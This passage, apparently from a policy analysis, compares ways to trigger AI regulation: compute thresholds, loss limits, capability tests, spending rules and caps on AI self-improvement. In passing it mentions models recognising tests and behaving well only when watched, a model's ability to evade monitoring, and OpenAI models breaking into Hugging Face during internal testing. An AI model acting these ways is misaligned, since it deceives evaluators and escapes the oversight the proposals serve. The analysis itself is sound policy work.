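| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the faster rate, a capability that initially needs as much computation as California's threshold needs much less than Europe's threshold two years later. After two years of sixfold annual progress and falling chip prices, a developer could match Heim and Koessler's $70 million run of 2024 for about $1 million.

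These rates are averages over general benchmarks, and nobody has shown that the compute a model needs to help with a nerve agent or a cyberattack falls at the same rate. Companies also keep many of their methods secret, so a small firm cannot always use them. Nesov guesses that the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third. If Fable 5.0 did take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

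A fixed threshold leads to two opposite errors. Suppose one company uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2024 to train an ordinary office assistant in 2026. Another uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP and methods that have improved sixfold a year since then. Its model is as good as one that would have taken

36 × 5 × 10^25 = 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP

in 2024. California's threshold covers the office assistant and exempts the much stronger model.

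Both errors grow with time. Developers will train more and more ordinary models above any fixed threshold, as Kumar and Manning's forecasts indicate, while better methods let strong models stay below it. Raising the threshold would spare more of the ordinary models but miss more of the strong ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Lawmakers can reduce the harm from covering ordinary models by keeping the duties light, but that does not help with strong models the law does not cover.

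### Compute at run time

A training threshold also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and learned from 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An answer of 500 tokens then takes

2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10^14 FLOP,

and 100,000 tokens of reasoning about a hard problem take 2 × 10^16. The second user has the model work 200 times as long, yet the extra computation is less than two billionths of what the training took.

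Adding the run-time compute for a single task to the training total would therefore make no practical difference, even when longer reasoning lets the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail. If the total included every user's run-time compute, it would mainly measure how popular the model was, since a billion short answers a day would match the training compute after 120 days. The practical solution is to test a model with plenty of time and tools, so that the tests cover what a determined user could get from it.

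### What each replacement would require

Lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed several replacements for the current thresholds. The proposals differ in how early a developer knows whether it is above the threshold, and in what an outsider needs in order to verify this.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Before training | Records of chips and training runs |
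| Pretraining loss | Forecast before training, measured during it | The model and a shared sample of text |
| Capability tests | Once there is a partly trained model to test | The model and expert testers |
| Company's research spending | From its budget and yearly accounts | Audited accounts |
| Share of compute used for self-improvement | While the work is under way | Internal records of what the chips were doing |

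How well each one tracks harm is a separate matter, and the answers do not follow the order of the table.

### A lower threshold: Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Crossing that threshold would not be enough to block a release. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk.

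A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover most of the Claude models that California's figure misses, but lowering it that far would offset only one or two years of progress in training efficiency. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 after about 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it improves threefold.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he said on 30 November that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison, since some frontier models had taken less than ten times the proposed amount. But Sacks is right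 that the threshold would cover more developers over time, because on Heim and Koessler's figures a run of 10^25 operations will cost just under $1 million by 2030. Lawmakers could answer most of the objection by exempting developers with little revenue, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, though that would also exempt well-funded start-ups.

Safety advocates objected instead that the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026,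 *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has promised changes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The advocates objected to what the bill would let the government do, so Congress could address their criticism without changing the 10^25 threshold.

### Limits on pretraining loss

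Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 2.5 for GPT-4o, which had a log-perplexity of 0.904.

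A limit on loss avoids the main fault of a compute threshold because it accounts for better training methods, which lower a model's loss and bring it closer to the limit.

Kaplan raised three objections, which oaoage summarises. First, loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Second, developers can shift the loss figure by changing the training mix or the test format. Third, a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. The figures oaoage gives from Kaplan's article support the first objection. Higher scores on the capability index are better.

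| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140. Ho and colleagues, who use a different scale, agree about OpenAI's two models. They rate o3 at 2.51 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, and they found that task length grows with the exponential of 3.69 times the rating. That implies o3 could complete tasks about

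e^(3.69 × 0.42) ≈ 4.7

times as long. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

Differences in how companies split text into tokens also make loss per token hard to compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and shorter tokens are easier to guess. Suppose one company's model divides a line of 100 characters into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another's divides it into 40 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. The total loss is 20 for both, so they predict the line equally well, but the second seems far closer to any limit on loss per token. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character on text that no company has trained on. In *Analysis of limiting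 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent body could prepare such a test fairly easily.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A developer could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test data would make its loss infinite, though it might still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, and they would find it hard to tell cheating from a genuine change of method.

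Companies would also keep discovering better methods while the limit held. At a rate of sixfold a year, six months of unused progress is equivalent to 2.4 times as much compute, and a company could apply all of it as soon as the limit was lifted or a rival broke it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because they think a delay is worthwhile, and they would like it more if it came with limits on research into training methods. They also think it plausible that further training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss alone would not prevent the outcome that worries them most.

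The loss proposal needs a more reliable measure than California's SB 53 does. Crossing SB 53's compute threshold leads to reports, so a misleading number results in some unnecessary paperwork. Under a limit on loss, a misleading number would stop one company's work and let another company's riskier work continue. Loss is much easier to defend as a signal that a model needs early testing, and even then a regulator should separately check for gains from reinforcement learning.

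### Capability tests

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A capability-based trigger, which depends on what a model can do in tests, fits the harm most closely. A model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent is dangerous whether its training took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. Lawmakers also would not have to adjust the threshold whenever training became more efficient.

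Tests give later notice, because a developer can test saved copies of a model during training but cannot test anything before training starts. This counts against tests under the criteria for California's yearly review. Tests also become less reliable if models recognise them, since a model may then behave well because it is being tested. Pachocki expects further increases in this "evaluation and training awareness".

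Expensive tests on every new model would burden small companies, so a regulator might start with a cheap general score. Ho and colleagues' single rating accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. The rating is good enough to decide which general-purpose models deserve closer tests for weapons or hacking capabilities. But a specialised model that designs proteins might fail every ordinary benchmark, so a regulator would need a separate trigger for such models, perhaps the kind of data used in training.

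### Triggers based on the company

In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed an entity-based trigger that depends mainly on a company's research spending, and Anthropic's disclosure makes that proposal look better. Suppose a company trains 20 models in a year with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each. None reaches 10^26 FLOP, but together they use 10^27. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though single runs turned out smaller than outsiders thought. A company's total spending is therefore still a good guide to who will build the next frontier model.

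The duties could also begin before any particular model exists and continue through internal testing, the stage at which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A company could still avoid them to some extent by classifying research as product development or moving it to another firm. SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue, and a spending rule would need similar provisions.

A spending trigger can give a government early access to the companies at the frontier, but it is weakest against imitators. If a capability that cost $70 million in 2024 costs $1 million two years later, firms far below any sensible spending limit can reproduce it. The government gets no warning about a model that a small group trains later with published methods. Proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips have the same problem. backslashN fears that unmonitored computers could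 soon be enough for frontier training, or may already be. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which nobody has established.

### Limits on AI that improves AI

The newest proposals would limit how companies use AI to build better AI. In December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The official announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, says the bill would increase transparency and accountability and guard against rapidly escalating capabilities. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), from the local news site Focal News, reports that the bill would cap the share of computing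 power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent checkers would verify monthly safety reports.

If the bill works as Focal News describes, officials could update it much faster than SB 53, whose definitions only the legislature can change. But a percentage cap is an odd limit for this danger because it lets a laboratory do more self-improvement as its total number of chips grows. Under a hypothetical 10 per cent cap, a laboratory with a million chips could use 100,000 of them for self-improvement, while one with 200,000 could use only 20,000. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this, though officials would still have to lower it as methods improved. If methods improved sixfold each year, officials would have to lower the limit by about a third every quarter.

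Deciding what to count would be harder. An engineer who asks a chatbot to fix one line of training code is using AI to improve AI, and so is a company that lets thousands of agents design and run experiments on their own. A cap that included the first case would cover nearly all the work in a modern laboratory, but one limited to work done without people would be as easy to avoid as the cap proposed in the state's November review. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The problem would be more serious there, because the definition would decide whether the work could happen at all.

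Laboratories can measure some of this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. The company has published a first set of these figures and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Monthly reports of this kind would be useful even without a cap, because legislators could see how companies classify the work before writing a limit that depends on the classification.

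In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests limiting time instead of compute. He wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is a use-based rule for a company's own laboratory, which requires no count of operations and gives people time to study the model first. But because the proposed wait applies only to a "much stronger" model, a company could release many small improvements and never trigger it. A law would have to add up those improvements from a fixed starting point, using capability tests that include the model's skill at AI research.
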